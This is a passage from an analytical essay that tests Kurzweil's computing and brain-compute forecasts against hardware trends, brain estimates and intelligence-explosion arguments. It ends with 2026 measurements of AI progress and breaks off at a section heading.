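*What Next?*, a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Jim Gray, also describes separate periods of steady growth. Gray estimates that performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year from 1985. Kurzweil is therefore right that growth was faster at the end of the century than at the beginning. But two jumps in the growth rate are weak grounds for expecting it to rise every year after that.

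### How well exponential trends predict

A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. Researchers can test how well it forecasts by hindcasting, which means fitting it only to data up to some past date and comparing its forecast for the following years with what happened.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies. They used a generalised Moore's law in which the cost of each technology falls exponentially at its own rate, with random shocks along the way. In the simplest version, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus an independent shock of typical size $K$. If a forecaster estimates the average from $m$ yearly changes, the variance of the error $\tau$ years ahead is approximately

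$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, and it grows faster because even a small error in the trend adds up every year. With 20 years of data, the two terms are equal for a forecast 20 years ahead, but at 40 years the second is twice as large as the first. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows a shock in one year to affect the next. It predicted the size of forecast errors well across many technologies and horizons.

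Béla Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had earlier compared Moore's law with Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their result that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy's group also found that the square root of the forecast error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 2.5 percentage points for each year ahead, so a forecast twice as far ahead misses by roughly four times as much on that scale.

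In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond and other colleagues again found that Wright's law did only slightly better. The two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. One would expect this if production grows exponentially, because each doubling then takes the same time.

These studies support a modest version of Kurzweil's method. A steady exponential is a good first guess for the cost of many technologies, and forecasters can estimate how wrong it is likely to be. But the tests assume that the average growth rate stays constant, so they don't support a rate that keeps rising. And if Wright's law is the better explanation, costs fall because people keep making more of the product, and they would fall more slowly if production levelled off.

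### Why clock speeds stalled

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil attributed recent growth in computing power to two improvements. Engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years, and the smaller circuits also ran twice as fast. Together these gave four times the computing power every two years, or a doubling every year. Within a few years of the essay, circuits had almost stopped getting faster.

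A chip's clock speed is the number of steps it can take per second. Intel sold processors with a clock speed of 100 megahertz in 1994 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, an increase of 38 times. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors run at about 6 gigahertz. The obstacle was heat. The power a transistor uses as it switches is roughly proportional to

$$C_t V^2 f$$

where $C_t$ is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed.

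For about thirty years, engineers got around this by lowering the voltage. If they shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of $k$, its capacitance falls by the same factor, and they can also divide the voltage by $k$ and multiply the clock speed by $k$. Each transistor then uses $1/k^2$ as much power. Since $k^2$ times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip produces no more heat than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974.

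By the mid-2000s, chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor works as a switch, and at very low voltages it doesn't turn off completely, so current leaks through it even when it is idle. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinking and speeding up would multiply the heat from each square millimetre by $k^2$. Doubling the number of transistors in the same area this way would therefore double the heat.

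Manufacturers kept the clock speed nearly constant and used the additional transistors to do more calculations at once. This helps only with work that can be divided into parts. Neural networks divide very well because they consist largely of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time. Graphics chips, designed to calculate the colours of many pixels at once, turned out to suit them. A supporter of Kurzweil could reasonably describe this as the next technology emerging from a niche market to take over, as he expects, but the move to graphics chips didn't restore the old rate of growth.

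### The formula against a graphics card

Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. At ordinary precision, with 32 binary digits (bits) for each number, the card can perform about 105 trillion calculations per second. Neural networks can often use much less precise numbers, and with four bits for each number the card can perform about 1,680 trillion calculations per second. Nvidia advertises twice that, 3,352 trillion, by assuming that half the values in the network are zero and that the chip can skip them.

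| Type of calculation | Per second per 1,000 dollars | Shortfall from the formula's 2026 value | Year the formula gives for this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | $5.2 \times 10^{13}$ | 2,100 times | 2016 |
| 4-bit | $8.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 130 times | 2020 |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ | 66 times | 2021 |

The formula is therefore too high by a factor of more than 60 even on the most favourable count. Inflation accounts for some of this, because 1,000 dollars in 2001 bought as much as about 1,800 in 2026, and adjusting for it cuts each shortfall by nearly half. But a graphics card is only part of a computer, and including the cost of the other parts would widen the shortfall.

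The shortfall looks less dramatic when measured in years. The card appeared about nine years later than the formula predicts for ordinary calculations and about five years later for 4-bit ones, which isn't bad for a forecast made a quarter of a century ahead. But hardware is falling further behind the formula every year.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that their price-performance doubled about every two and a half years. In 2024 it estimated that the price-performance of AI chips was improving by about 30 percent a year, or doubling about every 32 months. Under Kurzweil's formula, it would double every 10.5 months by 2026, an improvement of about 120 percent a year. At Epoch's rate, 4-bit price-performance would reach the formula's 2026 value in about 2044, and 32-bit price-performance in about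 2054.

Epoch's estimate applies to a fixed precision, so counting the switch to lower-precision numbers as progress gives faster growth. Counting it seems fair, since Kurzweil predicted cheaper neural-network arithmetic and was right. But engineers can't repeat this gain for long. Going from 32 bits to four made the RTX 5090 sixteen times faster, and since a number needs at least one bit, they can halve four bits only twice more.

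The double exponential therefore does not fit the years since 2000. The simple exponential fits better, but its doubling time has grown from a little over a year in Nordhaus's last period to more than two and a half years in Epoch's estimate. The two series measure different machines, so the exact size of the slowdown is uncertain. Still, neither series fits easily with a growth rate that keeps rising or with the straight line Kurzweil described in 2024.

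### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

AI has nevertheless advanced very quickly since 2010, and much of the discussion of exponential growth is now about training compute, the number of calculations used to train one AI model. Training compute grows much faster than price-performance. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the training compute of the leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, or doubling every five to six months.

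Chips that improve by 30 percent a year can't produce such growth by themselves. Companies also buy more chips, run them for longer and keep them busier. If training compute grows by a factor $g$ a year and price-performance by a factor $p$, everything else must grow by $g/p$. These factors multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the share of growth that doesn't come from cheaper calculation is

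$$\frac{\ln(g/p)}{\ln(g)}$$

With $g = 5$ and $p = 1.3$, the share is $\ln(3.85)/\ln(5)$, or about 84 percent. With $g = 4$, it is 81 percent. Cheaper chips therefore account for less than a fifth of the growth in training compute. The next table shows that the result doesn't depend much on exactly how fast price-performance improves. Its last column uses the rate Kurzweil's formula gives for 2026.

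| Yearly growth in training compute | Share if price-performance grows 1.3 times | Share if it grows 1.4 times | Share if it grows 2.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 81% | 76% | 43% |
| 5 times | 84% | 79% | 51% |

Even if price-performance had followed Kurzweil's curve, about half the growth would have had to come from other sources. The calculation can't separate higher spending from longer training or better use of the chips. When $p$ refers to a fixed precision, the calculation also counts a switch to lower-precision arithmetic as better use of the chips.

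Longer training runs and better use of chips can't keep adding much growth for many years. Chip use can't exceed 100 percent, and if a company trains one model for several years, competitors will start later on better chips and finish first. Sustained growth at this pace therefore depends mainly on increased spending. Kurzweil's model allows for this, since he assumes that spending on computing grows exponentially, but the curve he compares with his data shows only how much computing a fixed sum buys.

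Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had capital spending of 410 billion dollars in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware in 2026. They planned to spend about 725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Only part of this money goes into training, because it also pays for land, buildings, power equipment and computers that run finished models.

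If this spending kept growing by 77 percent a year, it would equal the present output of the world economy in about nine years, so its growth will have to slow long before then. If budgets and training times stopped growing and chips were used no more efficiently, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance. At 30 percent a year, it would be less than four times larger after five years, compared with at least 1,000 times larger at the rate Epoch measured in 2024.

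## Estimating when a computer matches a human brain

To turn a growth curve into a date for human-level hardware, forecasters must estimate how many calculations per second a brain performs. Nobody can measure this directly, because a brain doesn't run countable instructions. Forecasters estimate it either from neurons and the connections between them, or from a small part of the nervous system whose work a computer can already do. Kurzweil and Moravec alone have published figures from $10^{13}$ to $10^{19}$ calculations per second, a millionfold range.

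### Counting connections

Kurzweil reached his 2001 estimate by multiplying three numbers:

$$10^{11}\ \text{neurons} \times 10^{3}\ \text{connections each} \times 200\ \text{calculations per second} = 2 \times 10^{16}$$

He assumes that the connections do most of the calculating and that each one performs a simple calculation 200 times a second. He leaves out the rest of the neuron because he thinks its complexity mostly serves to keep the cell alive.

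Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes how ion channels, the molecules that produce a neuron's electrical signals, differ from one part of a cell to another and from one neuron to the next. Simple models that ignore such details work for many neurons but fail badly for some. An estimate of when a computer will match a human brain depends on whether these details matter for thinking or only for the exact behaviour of individual cells.

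In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil gives a figure for each possibility. For reproducing the important details of every neuron and connection, he assumes 100 signals per second at each connection and 1,000 calculations per signal, for a total of $10^{19}$ calculations per second. For reproducing only what each brain region does, he estimates $10^{16}$, which is the total he would get by assuming one calculation per signal. He bases his dates on the lower figure.

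Kurzweil's best evidence for the lower figure is the engineer Lloyd Watts's computer model of part of the human hearing system, which locates and identifies sounds in real time. Kurzweil says such efficient models need about 1,000 times less computation than the neurons could theoretically perform. But scientists understand the early stages of hearing unusually well, and the same reduction may not be possible for the regions that handle planning or language.

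In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil lowers the estimate again, to about $10^{14}$. He now assumes that neurons fire about once a second on average, whereas his 2001 figure assumed a rate close to the maximum.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec avoided most assumptions about single neurons by starting with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement and sends the results to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimates that the retina makes a million such detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to do the retina's job. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain.

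This assumes that a gram of brain does as much useful computing as a gram of retina. The estimate also depends on how the retina figure is scaled up. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled it by the number of neurons and got $10^{13}$, a tenth as much.

Moravec checked the larger figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was about as fast at chess as a general-purpose computer running $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured the fraction. Kasparov would have been using 30 percent of his brain if it performs $10^{13}$ calculations per second, and 0.03 percent if it performs $10^{16}$. Neither percentage is obviously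 absurd, so the chess match doesn't narrow the range of estimates for the brain much.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that by the 2020s cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the human brain. He expected them to take longer to match human intelligence, and wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that robots with computers this powerful would start to rival it by 2050.

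### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the most thorough review of the question, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations per second on numbers with a fractional part.

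His mechanistic method is a more careful version of Kurzweil's multiplication. A brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ connections, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, which makes $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals per second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s to match the brain.

The functional method, which Moravec used, scales up from a part of the brain that a program can imitate. The communication method, which Carlsmith treats briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information internally.

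The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling. Erasing one bit of information releases at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At body temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the number of bits it can erase per second is at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations per second. The real figure is probably far lower, since neurons use much more energy than the physical minimum.

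Carlsmith concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. Both estimates concern how much computing would be enough, so they don't rule out a clever program that needs less computing than the brain uses.

### How far the date moves

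Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that errors of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the brain estimate would shift his dates by only a few years. If the true figure is $F$ times the estimate and computing power doubles every $D$ years, the date moves by

$$D \log_2 F$$

A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about three years at the rate Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives for the early 2020s, nearly seven if computing power doubles every two years, and almost nine at the 30 percent annual growth that Epoch measured. A range of four orders of magnitude, such as Carlsmith's mechanistic one, therefore corresponds to about 12, 27 or 35 years at these three rates.

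The table shows the year in which 1,000 dollars buys enough computing power to match each estimate of the brain's capacity. The last column starts from the 4-bit speed of the RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 and assumes growth of 30 percent a year.

| Estimate | Calculations per second | Kurzweil's 2001 formula | Growth of 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, by number of neurons | $10^{13}$ | 2013 | Before 2025 |
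| Moravec, by size; Kurzweil, 2024 | $10^{14}$ | 2017 | Before 2025 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | $10^{15}$ | 2020 | 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, by function | $10^{16}$ | 2023 | 2034 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | 2024 | 2037 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, in detail | $10^{19}$ | 2032 | 2061 |
| Carlsmith, very probably enough | $10^{21}$ | 2037 | 2078 |

Kurzweil's claim holds under his own formula, in which the whole table spans 24 years. At the measured rate of 30 percent a year, the last four rows alone span 44 years. Under the formula, 1,000 dollars also buys the capacity of all ten billion human brains in 2049, about 25 years after it buys the capacity of one. At the measured rate, that step would take 88 years.

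Whether a 1,000-dollar computer has already matched the brain depends on which estimate is used. It has by Moravec's estimate, but it is still more than a decade from doing so by Kurzweil's 2001 figure. By lowering his estimate to $10^{14}$, Kurzweil turned a missed hardware forecast into a successful one. He had a good reason, since neurons fire more slowly than he had assumed, but an estimate that can change this much is a weak test of the forecast.

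### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil accepts that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. In 2001 he described two main ways to get the software, one of which was to train large neural networks, perhaps combined with other methods, until they could understand language. He expected computers to read documents on their own by the 2010s and then to work through the world's books and scientific journals.

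He found the other way, reverse engineering the brain, more compelling. This means scanning the brain closely enough to work out what each region does and then writing programs that do the same. He expected it to become possible in the 2020s to map every neuron and connection in a human brain.

Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* raises the possibility that someone will find the missing idea for human-level software only after the computing power to run it is already cheap. Such a program could then spread or speed up almost at once, because it would not need better machines.

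Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the software would not be ready by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out their reasoning. Engineers would have to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build an equivalent from scratch. Copying also requires understanding, because a scan doesn't reveal how the parts behave. Scientific understanding advances irregularly, and they saw no sign that it was accelerating exponentially. They thought AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch and would progress slowly for similar reasons.

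Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that each advance in understanding a natural system requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They thought the brain was especially hard to understand because evolution had shaped every structure in it for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. *The Pace Of Progress* (The Dish, 2011) quotes their observation that the closer scientists look at neurons, the more variation they find.

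In terms of the economists' growth equation, Allen and Greaves are claiming that $\varphi$ is low for brain science, and perhaps negative, so past discoveries do little to speed up the next ones. They offer no measurements, which AI Impacts criticizes. It says that without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, nobody can tell whether slow progress will still reach its goal by a given date.

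### The argument from the genome

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. His main argument against the complexity brake is that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the genome that specifies it is small. The human genome contains about six billion bits, but much of it is repetitive, and in 2010 Kurzweil estimated that it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, or 400 million bits.

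He is right that this is far too little information to specify every connection separately. Identifying one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of $10^{14}$ connections would take about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, about nine million times what the compressed genome contains. Even the uncompressed genome is much too small. So the brain must develop by general rules and acquire most of its detail through growth and experience.

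The brain also repeats its circuits. Kurzweil says that the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. He thinks the cortex, which handles most abstract thought, repeats a basic circuit for recognising patterns. His later book puts the number of copies at about 300 million, and the science writer Matt Ridley found the book persuasive on this point.

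Repetition would make the research much easier. A scientist studying how 100 different parts interact in pairs has 4,950 pairs to examine. If the parts form ten modules of ten, and each module acts as a unit, there are 450 pairs within modules and 45 pairs of modules. That makes 495 in total, a tenth as many. According to Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, the hope of such a reduction helps explain why the neuroscientist Christof Koch joined the Allen Institute, a brain research centre Allen had founded, despite his own pessimistic calculation of how long the work would take.

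The biologist P. Z. Myers rejected the genome argument a year before Allen's article. In Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), he compares an artificial brain to a perfect imitation of a computer processor, which would still need software that understanding the processor would not supply. According to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), Kurzweil and Myers agree that nobody can work out the brain's design from the genome alone, but disagree about whether the genome's size limits how complex that design can be.

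Information theory helps to settle this. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest complete description of the newborn brain's design in a given language. Then

$$K_{\text{computer}} \leq K_{\text{DNA}} + c$$

where $c$ is the length of a program that interprets DNA as a growing body does. Kurzweil counts $K_{\text{DNA}}$, but $c$ has to include the relevant behaviour of cells and molecules. One reader commenting on *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* pointed out that he could encode all of Wikipedia in a single bit if he were allowed to use Wikipedia as one of his symbols.

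The genome argument therefore refutes the claim that evolution shaped every structure separately. It doesn't show that the design would be short in a programming language, and even a short program can be extremely hard to find.

### Trained networks

The software that transformed AI came mainly from training. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards to train a neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and it recognised objects far better than competing programs. Later networks learned language by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of a network's connections to reduce its errors, so nobody has to write down the rules of grammar or explain how people understand a sentence.

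Performance rose predictably with training compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that, when neither data nor network size was the bottleneck, prediction error $L$ fell with training compute $C$ approximately as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much compute reduced prediction error by about 11 percent. Small improvements in prediction accompanied large improvements in translation, programming and answering questions.

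Moravec's general view has held up best. He argued in 1998 that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. His evidence was that robotics researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions per second through the 1970s and 1980s, and that robots began to drive long distances once that speed rose a hundredfold in the 1990s.

Kurzweil was right about machines learning from text, which he regarded as the less compelling of his two routes. Reverse engineering the brain contributed much less than he expected. The brain inspired neural networks, but the successful ones use very simple artificial neurons. Kurzweil had cited networks that modelled biological neurons in detail as a sign of progress. Brain mapping has moved more slowly than he predicted. In Asimov Press's *Barcoding Brains*, the research organisation E11 Bio still describes a complete wiring map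 of a mouse brain as a five-year goal costing 100 million dollars.

Modern AI resembles what his genome argument describes, a small design that acquires most of its complexity from experience. The programmer Andrej Karpathy has published about 600 lines of code for training a small language model, and the trained model contains over 100 million learned numbers. The critics' objection applies here too, since those 600 lines rely on far longer software libraries.

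Allen and Greaves have so far been right that a detailed understanding of the brain would come slowly, but they were wrong to expect this to hold back AI built from scratch. Engineers can train a network without understanding what it has learned, so the complexity brake delays explanation much more than performance.

The success of training doesn't confirm Kurzweil's hardware dates, because they refer to a 1,000-dollar computer, and companies train their best models on thousands of chips costing far more. A fairer comparison is between training compute and the calculations a brain performs while a person grows up. Twenty years is about $6.3 \times 10^8$ seconds, so at Kurzweil's 2001 rate a brain performs about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ calculations by the age of 20. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

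The match is close, but Carlsmith's mechanistic range would put the 20-year total anywhere from $6 \times 10^{21}$ to $6 \times 10^{25}$. Training compute crosses that range in about six years at the rate Epoch measured in 2024. Kurzweil's claim that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter is therefore more accurate for training compute than for price-performance, the measure he applied it to.

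Language models also learn from far more text than people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 50,000 times as much text. None of the brain estimates covers how much data a machine would need, and the amount of data has turned out to matter as much as the machine's speed.

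## From human-level machines to superintelligence

If Kurzweil's trend simply continued, machines would pass human level. In Good's intelligence explosion, they would do so much faster, because they would take over the design of better machines. Kurzweil relies on both ideas, but a steady trend in computing doesn't establish that an explosion will follow.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

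In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good assumes that people can build a machine that far surpasses them at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concludes that the machine could design better ones and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He expects the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, but he declines to guess how later ones would work, because machines would design them.

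Good's argument is weak at its last step. If people have built the best machine they can, a better designer could improve on it. But the second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third might improve on the second by even less. Good gives no reason why the improvements should stay large.

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a stricter version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It has three premises:

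1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If so, there will soon be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds the condition "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, resource shortages, or a decision by people or machines not to continue.

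To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to imitate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. A method based only on copying the brain might stop at human level, because a more exact copy wouldn't be more intelligent. Chalmers thinks machine learning is easier to extend, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

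The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer and the thesis holds, it can design a machine at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. About 50 such steps would multiply intelligence by more than 100. Chalmers considers this thesis the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

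### A thousand faster scientists

Kurzweil's version adds speed. In his 2001 essay he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and working a thousand times as fast. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use it to improve their own minds. Once they were a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so the conversion is right, but it applies only to thinking time. If an experiment took a week, the wait would feel like 19,000 years to these scientists.

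Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the speed argument its simplest form in 1996, in a passage Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that machines begin to do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

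Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Yudkowsky later withdrew this estimate. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks machines might still come close to the physical limits.

Computing speed would never become infinite at a fixed date if part of each cycle couldn't be shortened. If three months of the original 24 go into manufacturing the new chips, for example, the cycles take 24 months, 13.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, and never fall below three months. Computing speed would still end up doubling about four times a year.

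### How much the next improvement gains

Whether an explosion happens depends on how large each improvement is compared with the one before. In the table below, intelligence starts at 100 and the first generation of machines gains 10 percent. The columns differ only in the percentage gains of later generations.

| Generation | Each gain is half the last | Each gain is 10 percent | Each gain is 1.2 times the last |
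|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 116 | 121 | 123 |
| 5 | 121 | 161 | 200 |
| 10 | 121 | 259 | 953 |
| 20 | 121 | 673 | about 8.6 million |

The columns are hard to tell apart after two generations, but by the twentieth, one has stopped at 121 and another has passed eight million. Early successes at self-improvement are therefore poor evidence of an intelligence explosion.

Shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling. If successive gains were 10 percent, then half of that, a third of that, a quarter of that and so on, intelligence would rise without limit. But it would take more than 600,000 generations to quadruple, so in practice it would seem to hit a ceiling.

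Chalmers admits that gains might halve each time but doubts that they will. He argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, finds this example weak because it comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different.

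Thorstad is right that one example can't support a claim about a hundred generations. But the table also shows how little anyone can conclude from the opposite guess, so the argument needs measurements of the gains.

### Walsh and the choice of scale

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks machines will surpass people without an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, so by 2046 or 2056, not long after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. But he thinks people may have to do much of the hard work of programming it themselves.

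He begins by pointing out that "exponential growth in intelligence" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale, because exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on the logarithm of that scale. Chalmers concedes this too, and notes that his own argument would fail on some scales. Both then assume that a reasonable scale exists.

Chalmers offers a better way around the lack of an agreed scale for intelligence. He shows that his argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps machines create successors with more of it, along with other abilities that rise as it rises. One can then measure whether better programs shorten the time needed to write the next ones.

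Walsh also adapts Vinge's remark that a faster-thinking dog still won't play chess, so Kurzweil can't derive superintelligence from speed alone. He then asks why an intelligence explosion should start at human level. This is a problem for Good but not for Chalmers, who allows that self-improvement could begin below that level or require intelligence above it.

Another objection comes from the theory of computation. If solving a problem with $n$ parts takes $2^n$ steps, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more part in the same time. Walsh concedes that approximate methods often work well on such problems. A machine could also far surpass people without solving these problems perfectly.

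Walsh argues that skill at a task differs from skill at improving oneself, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. He observed that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't helped them improve neural networks. That was true in 2016, but language models have since learned to program, which is a large part of AI research, so the objection is now much weaker.

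### Thorstad and the size of the claim

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. Superintelligence as its advocates describe it requires intelligence to grow by several factors of ten. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubles every two years. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this need unusually strong evidence, because fast growth often stops. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026.

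He gives several reasons to expect machine intelligence to slow down too. Discoveries become harder once researchers have used up the easy ones, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips. In drug research, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Energy, capital and the size of atoms limit hardware. And a process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers make nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster.

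The usual reply to the point about discoveries is that an explosion would change the number of researchers as well as their productivity. In the economists' equation, knowledge $W$ grows as $c\,N\,W^{\varphi}$, where $N$ is research effort. If machines do the research, and better knowledge yields more or better machines, then $N$ itself rises with knowledge, say as $W^k$. Growth becomes

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c\,W^{\varphi + k}$$

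This accelerates without outside help if $\varphi + k$ is greater than 1. The chip data imply a $\varphi$ of about 0.8, so $k$ would only have to exceed 0.2. Falling research productivity therefore makes an explosion harder but doesn't rule it out. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already allow for falling productivity, and says that those who propose them still have to show that the remaining assumptions hold.

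Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains. Walsh's point about scales is an objection to this argument. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the weaker player. A rating that rises in a straight line therefore represents exponentially rising odds of winning. The finding does show that each further step on these tasks has taken several times as much computing as the last.

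### What the measurements show in 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent after finding an error in the method.

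This looks like acceleration, but METR can no longer measure the best models properly. It can only estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time if the model fails enough of the tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its current tasks can't give reliable figures beyond that. The tasks are also mostly well-defined computer work, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace someone for two working days in an ordinary job.

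Epoch combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Since then it has risen about 14 or 15 points a year, in nearly a straight line, with no clear acceleration in 2026.

A straight line on the index needn't mean linear progress in anything else. Economists who use the index sometimes define capability as $e^{\text{score}}$, which turns a rise of 15 points into a factor of more than three million. Neither the score nor its exponential describes intelligence more correctly. The index alone can show that progress changed pace in 2024, but not whether AI caused the change.

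Measures of AI's part in research are closer to what Good had in mind. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it.

Claude's share of the work is also different from the gain in speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74 percent as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if everyone has to wait for experiments to finish.

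### Whether the feedback sustains itself

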